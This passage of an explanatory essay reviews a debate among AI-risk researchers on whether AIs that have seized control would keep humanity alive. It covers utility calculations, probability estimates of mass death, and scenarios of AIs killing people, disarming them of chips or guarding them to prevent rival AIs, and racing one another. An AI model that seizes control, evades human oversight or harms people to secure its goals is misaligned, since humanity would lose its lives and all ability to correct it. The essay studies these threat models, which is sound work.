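If saving people delays its expansion by a month, the AI loses 0.3 galaxies, so it will save them only if *k* is more than 0.3. This requires more than a slight concern for humanity, because the AI would have to value humanity as highly as 30 billion stars.

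Now suppose that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI, so that *G* matters less and less as it grows:

*U* = ln *G* + *k*

Losing a tiny share *f* of the galaxies lowers ln *G* by about *f*. The AI will therefore save people if *k* is more than 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so almost any concern for them would be enough. Christiano's argument works for this kind of AI but mostly fails for the AI that counts every galaxy equally.

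A commenter on the Redwood Research post used fruit to illustrate the same problem. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his money on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources to keep people alive, not merely preferring that they live if all else is equal. He admitted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people. But he thinks the kind of caring he describes is natural, because even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

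Another commenter replied that people are bad at caring in proportion to large numbers, and that an advanced AI with the same weakness would be worse at many other things. That may be true, but many people refuse to kill for a large gain because they follow a rule against killing, which they would keep even if they weighed large numbers correctly. An AI trained on human writing might pick up such a rule, and might also lose it as it became more capable. Nobody yet knows enough about how training shapes an AI's goals to say which is more likely.

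Even an AI that was willing to forgo a very small gain might never get round to doing so. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never act on their tiniest priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, because just attending to them takes more effort than they are worth. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at acting on them. Limited attention might stop an AI from hunting people down for their carbon, but it might also stop the AI from building them a shelter.

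An impatient AI would also lose far more by waiting. If it valued each year's results 10 per cent less than the previous year's, a month's delay would deprive it of nearly 1 per cent of everything it wanted, several hundred million times the value of the lost galaxies. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to make a deal with people.

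An AI might also care slightly about the wrong things. It might want more economic growth, fewer diseases or a prettier planet, and some ways of getting these would leave nobody alive. Some people who worry about extreme suffering would even prefer an indifferent AI to one with a few distorted human values. Greenblatt answers that an AI could do almost anything it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive elsewhere while giving up very little.

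### Guesses about who would survive

Greenblatt has published the most detailed estimates, all of which assume that AIs with their own goals have already taken over. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that they would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a 33 per cent chance that they would kill everyone. He later added a note that mass death now seemed less likely to him, and suggested a 40 per cent chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would.

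His 2025 post for Redwood Research sets out the steps. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail, for reasons such as impatience or neglect, at about 20 per cent. The chance that a motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion is then

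0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He raises this slightly because some AIs might care much more and others might not want to expand quickly. He then adds two other ways people could die.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| All causes | about 25% |

Many people could die without everyone dying, so he expects about half of humanity to die on average. He says the difference between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover probably shouldn't change what most people do about AI, since a takeover would be a disaster in either case.

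The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument could not put the chance of even a small motive above 10 to 15 per cent. He thought that if training had gone well enough for an AI to care about real people, it would probably have gone well enough to prevent the takeover. Putting 12 per cent into the same sum gives

0.12 × 0.8 ≈ 0.1,

so industrial expansion would kill most people in about nine cases out of ten, instead of three. Both figures are guesses about the minds of systems that don't exist yet, and no measurement of biomass or sunlight could tell us which is better.

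Another reply to Greenblatt implies that about 89 per cent of people would die after a takeover. Its author doubts that many dangerous AIs would calculate how many galaxies they would lose by sparing people. Some might instead discover something that overturned their understanding of the world, then kill everyone even if they lost a great deal by doing so. Calculations of what an AI would lose by sparing people all assume that it behaves sensibly by its own standards.

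### Killing people to prevent a rival AI

An AI could have strong reasons to kill people even if it had no use for their bodies or land. Soares's main example is the risk that people would build a rival. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them forever, especially since they would try to evade monitoring.

Shulman disagrees, saying that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. Human bodies together use about 800 GW, or two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. If the guards used a hundred times as much, they would take only 0.2 trillionths of the Sun's output. Christiano similarly thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost completely safe from people with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

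These figures apply to an AI that has already spread into space. Guards that used a hundred times as much energy as human bodies would need 80 TW, about four times humanity's current total energy use, so an AI confined to today's power stations couldn't power them. It would have to rely on guards as efficient as Shulman expects, or find another way to stop people from building a rival.

Taking away people's computers would take much less effort. Several commenters argued that an AI could seize all the advanced chips and the factories that make them, and that people without modern technology couldn't build a superintelligence for a very long time. But billions of people depend on that technology for food, so an AI that destroyed too much of it would kill most of them anyway. Others thought an AI that kept improving itself would face more danger from its successors than from anything people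 could build.

Security is a stronger motive for killing people early on, when the AI is weak and people still control armies, power stations and computers. Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill many people in carrying out threats meant to make the rest back down, or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from fighting back. But Greenblatt suggests that an AI that still needed human allies in this period might find it useful to kill fewer people.

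### Haste when AIs fight each other

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding a few days sooner, but a single AI that got a few days ahead of its rivals might win a much larger share of the available resources.

Competition with rivals can greatly increase what an AI gains by ignoring people's safety. Suppose that ignoring it puts the AI a month ahead, which raises its chance of winning all the resources at stake by one percentage point. The month is then worth one percent of those resources, over 600 million times what it would be worth to an AI with no rivals. A concern for people that would easily have saved them if the AI had no rivals would be far too weak to save them during a war.

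Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That AI would have no reason for this kind of haste, which would make Christiano's low estimates of what it would give up by sparing people more relevant. Soares still expects people to die, because he doubts that the AI would care about them even slightly.

Several AIs might also avoid war by agreeing to divide up the solar system. They would then have no need to hurry, but they could easily leave people out of the agreement. One commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another for centuries and still took other people's land. People would benefit from the agreement only if at least one of the AIs wanted them to survive and had enough power to insist on it.
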